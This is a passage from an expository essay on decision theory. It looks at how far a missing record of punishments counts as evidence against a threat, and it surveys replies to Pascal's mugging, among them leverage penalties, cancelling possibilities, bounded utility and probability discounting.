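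The stranger has the same problem. He has a reason to *intend* to punish refusal, since the intention might get him paid, but he will have no reason to punish you once you have refused. Kavka had already described this kind of intention in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He called it "self-stultifying" because, if it succeeds, it prevents the situation in which anyone would act on it. He also mentioned that you can get around this by handing the punishment over to a machine or to somebody eager to inflict it, or by trying to become someone who would go through with it.

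Bluffing is another option. As Kavka points out, deterrence depends on what the other side believes, so an empty threat can work as well as a real one if nobody realizes it is empty.

### A record without punishments

In the game with the deposit, the stranger's threat is real and effective, yet he punishes nobody. As Schelling puts it, "a successful threat is one that is not carried out". If you searched the police files for people the stranger has ruined, you would expect to find none whether he was harmless or an extortionist whose targets all paid. The likelihood ratio of finding none is therefore close to 1, so p stays at about 0.001 and the threat argument is as strong as it was before the search.

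The ratio isn't exactly 1, because threats sometimes misfire. Schelling notes that the threatener may misjudge what the target cares about or fail to get his message across, and that a dog that bites trespassers may also bite people who aren't trespassing. Suppose an effective extortionist punishes one target in a hundred for such reasons, and the police always hear of it. If he has threatened 20 people, the chance that the police have no record of him is still 0.82. If he has threatened 500, it is less than 0.01. An empty record is therefore good evidence against an extortionist who has been threatening hundreds of people for years, but almost no evidence against one who has just started.

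Nuclear deterrence is the best-known example of this problem. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. It is tempting to say that the threat of retaliation has kept the peace, but the same record would exist if no nuclear power had ever wanted to attack another. Here is a rough comparison with invented numbers:

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of no nuclear attack since 1945 | Probability after |
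|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wanted to attack | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Somebody wanted to, but feared retaliation | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Somebody wanted to, and did not fear retaliation | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

On these figures, the decades without an attack nearly rule out an eager attacker who feared nothing. They provide very little evidence about whether fear of retaliation deterred an attacker or there was no would-be attacker, since these two explanations started with equal probabilities and ended at 0.45 and 0.50 respectively.

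We also can't tell from the record whether anyone would really have retaliated. Kavka imagines a nation whose leaders think that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will prevent an attack, but who also know that retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people. If the attack came, they would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. If their rival believed the threat, the record would be the same whether or not they were bluffing. Schelling says in *The Art of Commitment* that governments have made threats sincerely and then changed their minds when the time came, so even an honest statement of intent wouldn't settle the question.

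### The chain store

In the letter game, the stranger gained nothing from punishing you because he was dealing only with you. If he planned to write to other people, he might ruin you as an example to them. Ruining you would cost him 500, and if he demanded 50 from each later target, he would profit if the example persuaded at least eleven of them to pay who would otherwise have refused.

The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that this motive is harder to justify than it looks. Trockel (1986) describes Selten's example in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns, and one local rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and the rival earns 1 elsewhere. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case each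 earns 0.

In the last town, the owner has no later rivals to frighten, so he will share. *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that because everyone knows this, a price war in the nineteenth town would gain him nothing, so he should share there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All 20 rivals enter, and the chain earns 40. Yet if the owner fought the first seven rivals and this kept the next nine out, he would earn 45 from those nine towns alone. The paradox is that the backward argument rules out deterrence, which Selten found the more plausible outcome.

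In 1982 two pairs of economists, Kreps and Wilson and Milgrom and Roberts, found that a little doubt is enough to change the result. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the owner profits from price wars or can only respond with one. An ordinary owner then has a reason to fight early, so that rivals will think he is aggressive. The rivals foresee this, so nearly all stay out until the last few towns. Trockel accepts that such doubt is usually realistic, but he wanted a solution for Selten's original case, in which everyone knows the payoffs. He redraws the game so that each rival must choose without knowing whether the owner has already decided to fight, and argues that deterrence is then compatible with full rationality.

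Under the 1982 result, the record in most of the towns would be empty. An observer would see no rivals and no price wars, even though the owner is almost certainly an ordinary businessman who would prefer to share the market. The result also shows that backward induction depends heavily on everybody being *certain* of everybody else's motives.

### What can still be evidence

If a lack of punishments is such weak evidence against a threat, we have to look at the things that make the threat possible. Some of these would leave traces even if every target complied.

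- **The ability to punish.** You can find out whether the stranger has the means to cost you 100,000, just as governments can count each other's missiles.
- **An incentive.** *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of when extortion is feasible, says that it works best when the threatener stands to gain much and lose little, when the demand is small beside the threatened harm, and when carrying out the threat would hurt the target far more than the threatener. The letter does well on the last two points and badly on the first, since the stranger risks 500 to gain 50.
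- **A means of commitment.** This might be a deposit, a reputation or an accomplice with instructions that nobody can revoke. If the stranger could carry out the threat only in the distant future, he would find it hard to show that he was committed, because he couldn't prove it by carrying out part of the threat now.
- **A communicated demand.** Schelling notes that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't reach the family. The target has to know what the threatener wants and what will happen otherwise, so an effective extortionist should leave letters and payments behind even if he leaves no victims.
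- **Conduct after past refusals.** If you can find somebody who refused to pay, you can see what the stranger did next.

Past refusals are especially informative because a real threat and a bluff should lead to different outcomes when someone refuses. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a stranger who was going to ruin you would have ruined someone who refused him earlier, while a harmless stranger would have left that person alone. Finding one person who refused and came to no harm lowers p from 0.001 to about 0.0001, and you should no longer pay. You would learn almost nothing about what happens to those who refuse from a thousand people who paid and came to no harm.

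You may also be able to change the stranger's incentives. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats a counterthreat that the target is certain to carry out as an extra cost of punishing. If the stranger knew that ruining you would bring retaliation costing him 2,000, punishing you would cost him 2,500 instead of 500. He would then profit from committing himself only if fewer than one target in 51 refused.

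### A reason to doubt the threat

"This man has never ruined anybody" and "this man would lose 500 by ruining you and gain nothing" are different kinds of objection. The first is about missing evidence, and it hardly affects p if his targets usually pay. The second is about his incentives. If it is true, it is a positive reason to think he will leave you alone, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater, and you can have that reason without searching any files.

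How far working through the game lowers p depends on how sure you are about the stranger. Suppose you arrived at 0.001 without thinking about his costs. You assigned 0.0008 to the possibility that he is an ordinary criminal who wants money, and 0.0002 to the possibility that he is vengeful, has misjudged his costs or has committed himself to carrying out the threat. Working through the game removes the 0.0008, because an ordinary criminal with no commitment wouldn't bother to punish you. That lowers p to 0.0002 and the expected loss from 100 to 20, so refusing is the better choice.

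The argument about incentives assumes a rational and uncommitted threatener, so it does not apply to the remaining probability of 0.0002. If the letter had threatened a loss of 1,000,000, that probability would give an expected loss of 200, and you would need another reason to doubt that the stranger was vengeful, mistaken or bound to carry out the threat.

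## Pascal's mugging and replies that lower the probability

If the stranger's letter had threatened a loss of 10¹² instead of 100,000, paying 50 would be the better choice as long as p, the probability of the loss, was above 5 × 10⁻¹¹. You could still get p below that by hiring enough independent investigators who each expose nine in ten real threats. After seven find nothing, p falls from 0.001 to about 10⁻¹⁰, and you should still pay. After an eighth also finds nothing, p is about 10⁻¹¹, the expected loss is 10, and you can refuse.

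The stranger then writes again, claiming that the loss will be 10¹⁴. If p stays the same, the expected loss is now 1,000, and you need two more investigators. He can increase the claimed loss much faster than you can hire people. Pascal's mugging is an extreme version of this problem, in which the mugger can make the stakes as large as he likes.

### Five dollars or 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagines a mugger who claims that our world is a computer simulation and claims to have magic powers "from outside the Matrix". The mugger threatens to use a computer outside the simulation to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over five dollars.

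The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrows as a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows produce a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, about 7.6 trillion layers high. The known universe has far too few atoms to write that number out, and the mugger's number, which has four arrows, is much larger.

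Yudkowsky agrees that the mugger's story is extremely improbable, since it requires that our world be a simulation, that the world outside be able to run computations of any finite size, and that this particular person be in contact with it. But he points out that the probability is nowhere near as small as 3↑↑↑↑3 is large. If the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. So the expected number of deaths from refusing is enormous, and preventing them costs five dollars.

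Yudkowsky said he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than conclude that you should pay, but he couldn't say what was wrong with the calculation. A person can refuse the mugger without finding the error. He was worried about an AI built to choose by this calculation, because it would act on the answer.

### Pascal loses his wallet

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. The victim is the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal double the contents of his wallet the next day if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger raises the offer to ten times the contents.

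The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers to pay back 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal replies that the wallet holds 10 livres. He might put the chance of getting 100 livres back at 1 in 1,000, but he doubts that the mugger even has 20,000.

So the mugger stops offering money and says instead that he comes from the Seventh Dimension and can use magic to give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. Pascal is committed to maximising expected utility and thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. He puts the probability that the mugger has these powers at one in a quadrillion (10⁻¹⁵), and the probability that the mugger both has them and will deliver on any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶).

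Suppose the 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth one day in expectation, so he would break even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸), which is worth 100 days in expectation, or 99 more than the money. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

It matters a little whether the mugger makes a threat or a promise, although the arithmetic is the same in both versions. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that committing in advance to ignore all blackmail might deal with the threat but gives you no reason to turn down a generous offer.

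### How the mugging differs from the wager

Hájek and Jackson showed that Pascal's own wager is invalid because its reward is infinite, which makes letting a coin decide whether to wager just as good as wagering. The mugging does not have this flaw because its reward is finite. If Bostrom's Pascal handed over his wallet only when a coin landed heads, his expected surplus would be 49.5 days instead of 99, so he does better by handing it over without the coin flip.

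Evidence also matters more in the mugging than in the wager. The wager's expected utility stays infinite even if you cut the probability of God's existence to a millionth of what it was. The same cut to Pascal's probability that the mugger will deliver would reduce the offer's expected value to about 0.0001 days, so he should keep his wallet. For any fixed size of reward, evidence can therefore settle whether to accept the offer.

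The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, including some who reward only atheists. Yudkowsky thinks this objection works well against the wager because infinite rewards are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel out. Finite rewards cancel only if the amounts and probabilities match. In Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal raises doubts about infinity just before he gives in, and the mugger assures him that the mugger's powers are "strictly finite".

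### How fast the probability has to fall

Pascal has already taken the lack of evidence for the mugger's magic powers into account, which is why he puts the probability at one in 10 quadrillion rather than one in ten. The mugger accepts that figure and works out how large a reward he needs to offer. To defeat the mugger's argument with a lack of evidence, you would have to show either that the probability is zero or that it is too small to justify accepting the offer, however large the reward.

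Assigning the mugger's story a probability of exactly zero is hard to defend. The story is far-fetched but not contradictory, and no evidence could raise a probability of zero, even if the mugger began performing miracles in front of you.

The other option can be stated exactly. Let N be the size of the threatened loss, p(N) the probability that you will suffer it if you refuse, and c the cost of paying. The mugger has no winning number only if p(N) × N is less than c for every N. This means that p has to fall at least in proportion as N rises. It isn't enough for larger threats to be less believable. In each row of this table, p starts at 0.0001 for a threatened loss of 10⁵, and the other figures are expected losses from refusing:

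| How p changes as N grows | N = 10⁵ | N = 10⁸ | N = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Falls with the square root of N | 10 | 316 | 31,600 |
| Falls in proportion to N | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Falls with the square of N | 10 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

If the price is 50, you keep your money only in the last two rows. In the second row, you still pay, even though you become more sceptical as the threats grow.

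A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed a similar test for any decision theory, which is whether it puts an upper limit on probability multiplied by utility. Another replied that this test is too weak if the limit is high, because with a limit equivalent to twenty happy years of life, muggers could take your money until you were close to starving.

### Why simplicity is not enough

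To assign such a probability, many people start from Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more likely. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff made this precise by treating each hypothesis as a computer program and halving its probability for every extra bit of length. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to write down starts with a probability of about one in a million.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky explains that assigning lower probabilities to stories with longer descriptions is enough to deal with smaller muggings. Suppose the mugger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. A full description of his home universe, his powers and his motives would surely take more than 332 bits, so its probability is below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and you can expect to save less than one life by paying. But the same reply fails if he offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10 to the power of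 a googol. For it to work, his story would have to take something like a googol bits to describe, but it clearly takes far fewer, since a few words are enough to specify the number.

The general problem is that a short program can produce a gigantic number. If adding an arrow to 3↑↑3 made the hypothesis ten bits longer, its probability would fall by a factor of about 1,000, while the number would go from 7.6 trillion to a tower of 3s 7.6 trillion layers high. Yudkowsky complains that Bostrom's version obscures this. Its offer of 10¹⁸ happy days doesn't trouble him, because he would put the chance that a random person could provide them below 1 in 10¹⁸.

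Solomonoff's method penalises a program for its length but not for the time or memory it needs to run. Penalising those too would make a simulation of 3↑↑↑↑3 people suitably improbable. Yudkowsky considered this in 2007 and called it a hack. Simulating tiny lights on a painted backdrop takes far less memory than simulating real galaxies, so anyone who adopted the penalty would have a reason to think the galaxies are fake.

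### When expected utility has no value at all

The problem raised by Pascal's mugging can arise without a mugger. The next person you pass might be planning to reward an unprompted gift of your wallet with quadrillions of happy days. If you take tiny probabilities seriously, you should count that possibility too, along with every other one like it.

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that under certain assumptions the sum has no answer. He considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment will respond to an action it hasn't tried. His assumptions are roughly these:

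- The agent's hypotheses include every rule that a computer program could carry out and that fits what the agent has observed.
- Each of these hypotheses has a probability above zero, and a computer program could calculate a positive figure that its probability never falls below.
- Utility has no upper or lower limit in size, and its size grows at least as fast as some unlimited function that a computer could calculate.

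The action's expected utility is the sum, over all hypotheses, of the utility under each one multiplied by its probability. There are infinitely many hypotheses, so the sum can converge only if the terms shrink towards zero. De Blanc shows that infinitely many terms have a size of at least 1. His proof uses the largest output that any of the first n programs can produce. As n increases, this output repeatedly overtakes any function that a computer could calculate. Such a function limits how fast the probabilities shrink, so there are always more hypotheses with enough utility to outweigh their improbability.

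If a computer can calculate the utilities, every expected utility has a definite value only when utility is bounded. In 2009, de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. This version assumes that the agent's utility depends only on its perceptions, an assumption de Blanc admits is questionable. He compares it to assuming that people care about perceiving their families rather than about their families. He lists several ways to avoid the result, such as ruling out some hypotheses or using utilities that no computer could calculate, and suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest.

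This problem also undermines the mugger's argument, which assumes that your choice affects only the threatened loss and how much money you have. Once you include every other remote possibility, neither paying nor refusing has a defined expected utility, so paying can't have the greater one. This doesn't justify refusing, because crossing the road and having lunch would have no defined expected utility either. To keep maximising expected utility without a limit on utility, you therefore need probabilities that fall fast enough as the stakes rise, but that doesn't show that the evidence supports such probabilities.

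### Bigger promises, smaller chances

*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) compares the mugging to a game in which one player names a number n, the other then names a number m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The second player can always win by naming a larger number. Bostrom's Pascal goes first, because he states how likely the mugger is to keep *any* promise before hearing what it is. Baumann argues that Pascal should become less confident that the mugger will keep the promise as the promise grows.

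When the mugger offered livres, Pascal lowered the probability as the offer grew. He thought the mugger much less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100, because few muggers have that much money. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that magic is different. If the mugger really can produce any finite amount of happiness, a quadrillion happy days may be no harder for him than ten. However much he promised, Pascal's probability would then never fall below the probability that he has unlimited powers and keeps his word, so he could eventually promise enough to make the deal worth accepting.

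A reader of that essay replied that the mugger's question was misleading. "Will he deliver on any promise he makes?" covers everything from quadrillions of days to an easy card trick, which he would probably manage. Learning which promise he has made gives you new information, so you should revise your answer. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show how far to revise it.

The size of the number could itself be evidence that the mugger is lying, since a liar can name a huge number as easily as a small one and has more to gain from it. To offset the larger stakes, though, the ratio of liars to genuine magicians among people naming a number would have to grow at least a thousandfold each time the number did. That could be true, but we don't have enough evidence about genuine magicians to check.

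Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who tries Baumann's approach. He says that his probability of receiving x days of bliss is

1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000))

With this formula, no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, another 2ˣ beings like him silently promise the same. Pascal gives this only one chance in 10¹⁸, but a promise of 100 days is now worth more than 100,000 days in expectation.

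Pascal responds by putting 2ˣ into his formula, and the mugger accuses him of changing his probabilities just to avoid paying. The accusation is only partly fair, because the original formula would have covered the Boss from the start if Pascal had applied it to the *total* reward on offer, however many beings were offering it. He still has no independent reason for choosing that formula, and Hiller and Hasan's Pascal admits this.

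### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested why the probability should fall in proportion to the stakes. If 3↑↑↑3 people exist, only a handful of them can decide what happens to all the others. So before you look at any evidence about who you are, you are extremely unlikely to be one of them. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky calls this reduction in probability a "leverage penalty" and puts the chance that a randomly chosen person is solely responsible for the fate of X people at no more than about 100/X.

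This doesn't obviously help Bostrom's Pascal, who is offered extra days of his own life and has no power over a crowd. But Yudkowsky mentions a more general version that counts points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. If we treated each future day of Pascal's life as a separate point, the penalty might apply to him too.

Yudkowsky's main worry is that someone who accepts the penalty might have to ignore overwhelming evidence. In his example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives, and you refuse because the probability that you could affect so many people is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows you the control panel, but you still don't believe him. You would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome those odds, and your eyes supply perhaps a million bits a second. It would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged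 themselves by chance to fake the whole experience than that the mugger was telling the truth.

A few days later, a colleague at your physics institute shows you simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, which would give everyone alive today enormous influence over the future. If you assign a tiny enough probability to anyone having that much influence, you have to tell her that the equations are wrong.

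The penalty is much less of a problem when the numbers are smaller. Yudkowsky estimates that if our descendants could fill the reachable universe with about 10⁸⁰ lives' worth of experience, the penalty for being one of the early humans they all depend on is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which you could get by looking around the room.

Suppose a mugger asks for five dollars to save N lives, and you think the chance he is telling the truth is at most about one in N. Without further evidence, you would expect paying him to save at most about one life. Then a hole opens in the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. His claim's probability rises from one in N to about a billion in N, so you can expect to save about a billion lives for five dollars, and paying is worthwhile. The same holds for a larger N, even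 a googolplex, because N cancels out and only the strength of the evidence matters.

This result is attractive because a mugger would have to supply evidence instead of a bigger number. But Yudkowsky is uneasy about a person who sees a hole in the sky, hands over the money, and still insists that the mugger is almost certainly lying. He says he would conclude that his original probability was wrong. The mugger replies that if some possible evidence would convince Yudkowsky, he should already give the story a reasonable probability. Yudkowsky refuses, though he accepts that this is not strictly coherent. He says that people who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs have to revise them when they are badly surprised, but that being asked to imagine the surprise isn't enough reason to.

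Yudkowsky also combines the leverage penalty with Solomonoff's penalty for complexity, because the leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. If the probability were exactly one in N, paying five dollars to save N people would save one expected life. But you could then offer the mugger a penny to save N/500 people, and at a probability of 500 in N you would again expect to save one life. Adding up the infinitely many values of N, each worth about one life, would also give an infinite total. Yudkowsky thought this combination was the best proposal available, but he called the problem "semi-open" and later changed that to "wide-open".

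### Do opposite possibilities cancel out?

A simpler reply is that the mugger might do the opposite of what he says. He might kill the people because you paid, or some other being might reward you for keeping your wallet. One of Yudkowsky's first readers pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" could, for all we know, cause immense suffering outside the simulation, yet nobody avoids typing it, since not typing it could just as easily do the same.

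Hiller and Hasan defend a version of this reply, which they call the "many muggers" response. In their dialogue, a stranger asks how likely it is that one of the mugger's companions will give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days because he refused to pay. Pascal sees no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's own offer. The mugger tricked him by drawing attention to one remote possibility and leaving out those on the other side. For every remote reward for paying, Pascal can suppose an equally likely and equally large reward for not paying, so he can ignore both.

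They caution that this doesn't allow you to ignore small probabilities in general. If you go for a drive, your emissions have a tiny chance of making the world worse and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel.

Yudkowsky objects that the probabilities on the two sides would have to match with impossible precision. With 10¹⁸ happy days at stake and a wallet worth one day, Pascal should pay if the probability of the reward is more than 10⁻¹⁸ higher after paying than after refusing. Even if the two probabilities were exactly equal before the mugger spoke, they would stay equal only if someone who planned to reward refusal were *exactly* as likely to say "I will reward you if you pay" as someone who planned to reward payment. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, a difference in some unimaginably distant decimal place would determine whether to pay.

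Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal should judge from his own position, and that he has no reason to give one side a greater total than the other. They also deny that the mugger's word counts in his favour. A being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, while an ordinary con man would. Suppose that one in a million beings with such powers would try this, and one in ten thousand people without them. Then the mugger's attempt divides the odds that he has such powers by 100.

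That is a good reason to think the mugger is a fraud, and it resembles the argument that the letter-writer would lose money by ruining you. But it concerns only whether he has the powers. Whether the possibilities cancel also depends on what he would do if he had them, and a being who says that he rewards payment seems at least slightly more likely to reward it than to punish it. Even if we know nothing about the honesty of such beings, having no idea which of two probabilities is larger is not the same as knowing that they are equal. The reply requires them to be equal, or the difference to favour refusing.

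### Distrusting rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, came to the problem through the more practical question of how to choose a charity. Some donors criticised GiveWell for preferring strong evidence to a high expected value on paper. GiveWell replied in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), and Karnofsky also proposed its argument as a solution to Pascal's mugging.

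His idea is to treat a calculation of expected value as a measurement, which may be a bad one, and to combine it with what you already believed. As *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* quotes him, life experience might lead you to think that the values of your actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now someone estimates that an action is worth X, and the typical error in such estimates (their standard deviation) is s. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the standard Bayesian adjustment gives

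adjusted value = X / (1 + s²)

| Estimated value | Typical error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

A careful estimate of 1,000 still counts for a lot. But if the error is as large as the estimate, as is likely when the figures are mostly guesses, a bigger claim is worth less. The mugger can't improve his offer by raising the number unless he also improves his evidence. Of the replies that lower the probability, this one is closest to what people seem to mean when they say "there's no evidence for that".

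This reply depends mostly on the bell curve, which gives an action less than one chance in 10²³ of being worth more than 10. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* doubts that anyone's experience of everyday decisions could justify such confidence about a sorcerer from another dimension, and adds that reasoning this way would leave you unprepared for rare, extreme events of any kind. A few decades of ordinary choices would fit just as well with a curve that had the same middle and much thicker ends, and if the ends were thick enough, the argument for paying the mugger could succeed again.

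The essay nevertheless recommends the same kind of scepticism, but as a starting assumption rather than a lesson from experience. You would assume that the probability of having a huge effect falls in proportion to its size. You could still have good reason to vote, since a one-in-N chance of deciding a close election matters if N people would benefit. An obvious objection is that this is motivated reasoning, because you would be choosing your beliefs to avoid a conclusion you dislike. The essay replies that Occam's razor has the same weakness. We can't justify it from experience without circular reasoning, and we accept it because we couldn't learn anything without it.

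One reader replied that many other assumptions would also let us learn, so usefulness alone gives us little reason to choose this one. The penalty on large effects also differs from Occam's razor. Without something like the razor we couldn't predict anything, while someone who rejects the penalty can still predict the weather and only gets into trouble when deciding what to do. If you tell the mugger that his premise is false because you have assumed so, he can fairly reply that your assumption is unsupported.

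### A mugging without magic

All these replies depend on the mugger's claims being wild. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the new mugger needs only a pint of beer. He meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and shows him academic work on the long-term future. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any one time, that allows about ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives.

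The mugger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everybody. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and is close to one that would stop the plague, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys the mugger a pint, humanity will survive. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the claim about the brewery a probability of one in a million if the plague is real. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion, so the expected number of lives saved by buying the pint is ten. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out before the billion years are up anyway. The mugger lets him divide the expected number by 100, which still leaves a tenth of a life.

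Baumann's reply helps little here, because the mugger didn't make up the size of the future. A leverage penalty for 10¹⁶ lives is severe, but ordinary evidence can overcome it. But the mugger can't raise the stakes whenever he likes, so a lack of evidence again has some force against his argument. If Pascal rang the brewery and learned that it had never employed a scientist, he might lower his probability from one in a million to one in a trillion, and the pint would save only a ten-millionth of a life. He might also reasonably think that one in a million was far too high from the start.

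Balfour's mugger has a second argument, which Pascal can't answer with a phone call. He says that every action has some tiny chance of causing or preventing human extinction. If Pascal drives to one shop rather than another, he is slightly more likely to crash into a diplomat on the way to sign a peace treaty. Pascal replies that he can invent a story in which the same trip lowers the risk. The first shop has calming blue packaging, and its rival's is an aggressive orange. Shopping at the first helps it stay in business, so some future leader is more likely to shop there too and less likely to make a rash decision.

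The mugger is impressed but points out that two stories need not be equally probable, and that with so many lives at stake, even the smallest difference in probability will outweigh everything else about the choice. Hiller and Hasan disagree and think that at least some of these risks cancel out. In the case of the shops, Pascal has no evidence about which way the probabilities differ and no practical way of getting any. When Pascal begs for a way out, the mugger suggests that he stop maximising expected utility, then says this was a joke.

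## Replies that change the rule for deciding

Balfour's mugger jokingly told Pascal to stop maximising expected utility, but several philosophers take the suggestion seriously. They accept whatever probability the evidence supports, but deny that you should multiply it by the size of the harm and act on the result. If they are right, the argument for acting on the threat has a false premise, and you could know this without investigating the threat.

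The two main proposals are bounded utility and probability discounting. Bounded utility puts a limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. It keeps premise 4, because you still maximise expected utility, but the harm of killing 3↑↑↑↑3 people can't exceed the limit, so premise 3 is false once p is small enough. Probability discounting rejects premise 4 and says you should treat every probability below some threshold as zero, however much is at stake.

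You can accept either proposal and still have to pay. In this example, the letter's sender demands 50 and threatens a loss of 10¹², with the same starting p of 0.001 and the same nine-in-ten investigators as before. The last three columns show the expected loss from refusing.

| Searches that found nothing | p | No change to the rule | Losses capped at 10⁹ | Probabilities below 10⁻⁶ ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
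| 0 | 10⁻³ | 10⁹ | 1,000,000 | 10⁹ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁷ | 100,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |

You can refuse after five fruitless searches under the cap, and after four under the threshold. (After three, p is about 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, just above the threshold.) The stranger gains nothing by writing again with a bigger number, because these figures are the same for any threat of 10⁹ or more under the cap, and for any threat at all under the threshold. So a lack of evidence can defeat the argument under either proposal, although neither depends on a claim about the evidence.

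### A limit on how bad things can get

Most people who favour bounded utility have in mind a curve that flattens out rather than a sudden cap. For example, you could count a loss of N as a harm of

10⁹ × N / (N + 10⁹)

A loss of 100,000 then counts as 99,990, so everyday decisions hardly change. A loss of 10¹² counts as 999 million, and no loss counts as more than a billion.

A limit on how much a reward can be worth can be very high and still justify refusing a particular mugger. In Bostrom's story, Pascal put the chance of getting his reward at 10⁻¹⁶ and valued his wallet at one happy day. He could have kept the wallet if he thought that no reward was worth as much as 10¹⁶ happy days, or about 27 trillion years.

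One standard defence of premise 4 also gives a reason, independent of the mugger case, to accept a limit on utility. It starts from four conditions on rational preference, known as axioms, and proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility. Kosonen (2022) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, that the standard axioms require utility to be bounded. A mugger who relies on them to defend premise 4 therefore can't also assume that the stakes have no limit.

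But harms may not stop getting worse. If the units in the letter were lives, a cap of 10⁹ would make the death of everyone on Earth no worse than the death of about one person in eight. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find a limit on badness especially hard to believe, because an extra year of terrible life doesn't seem less bad when many such years have come before it.

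A limit also leads to strange gambles. If losses are capped at 10⁹, you should prefer a 99.9% chance of losing 10¹⁵ to losing 10⁹ for certain, because the larger loss counts as no worse and you have a 0.1% chance of avoiding it. Beckstead and Thomas give an example with gains, in which 10¹⁰ years of happy life would take you almost to the upper limit and you choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra happy years add almost nothing on the bounded scale, so the extra second of misery can outweigh them, and you should take the first bet.

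If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, what you should do can depend on places you will never affect. Suppose wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago, so the world is already near its upper limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then have only trivial value. Beckstead and Thomas add that this makes some long shots attractive again. In their example, a utopia's historians are almost sure that its past was as good as its present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the historians are right, the world is so near its limit that even helping everyone adds little value. A policy that does so may therefore be worth less than one that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true, even though the theory is unlikely.

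### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero. He also introduced the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays you $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

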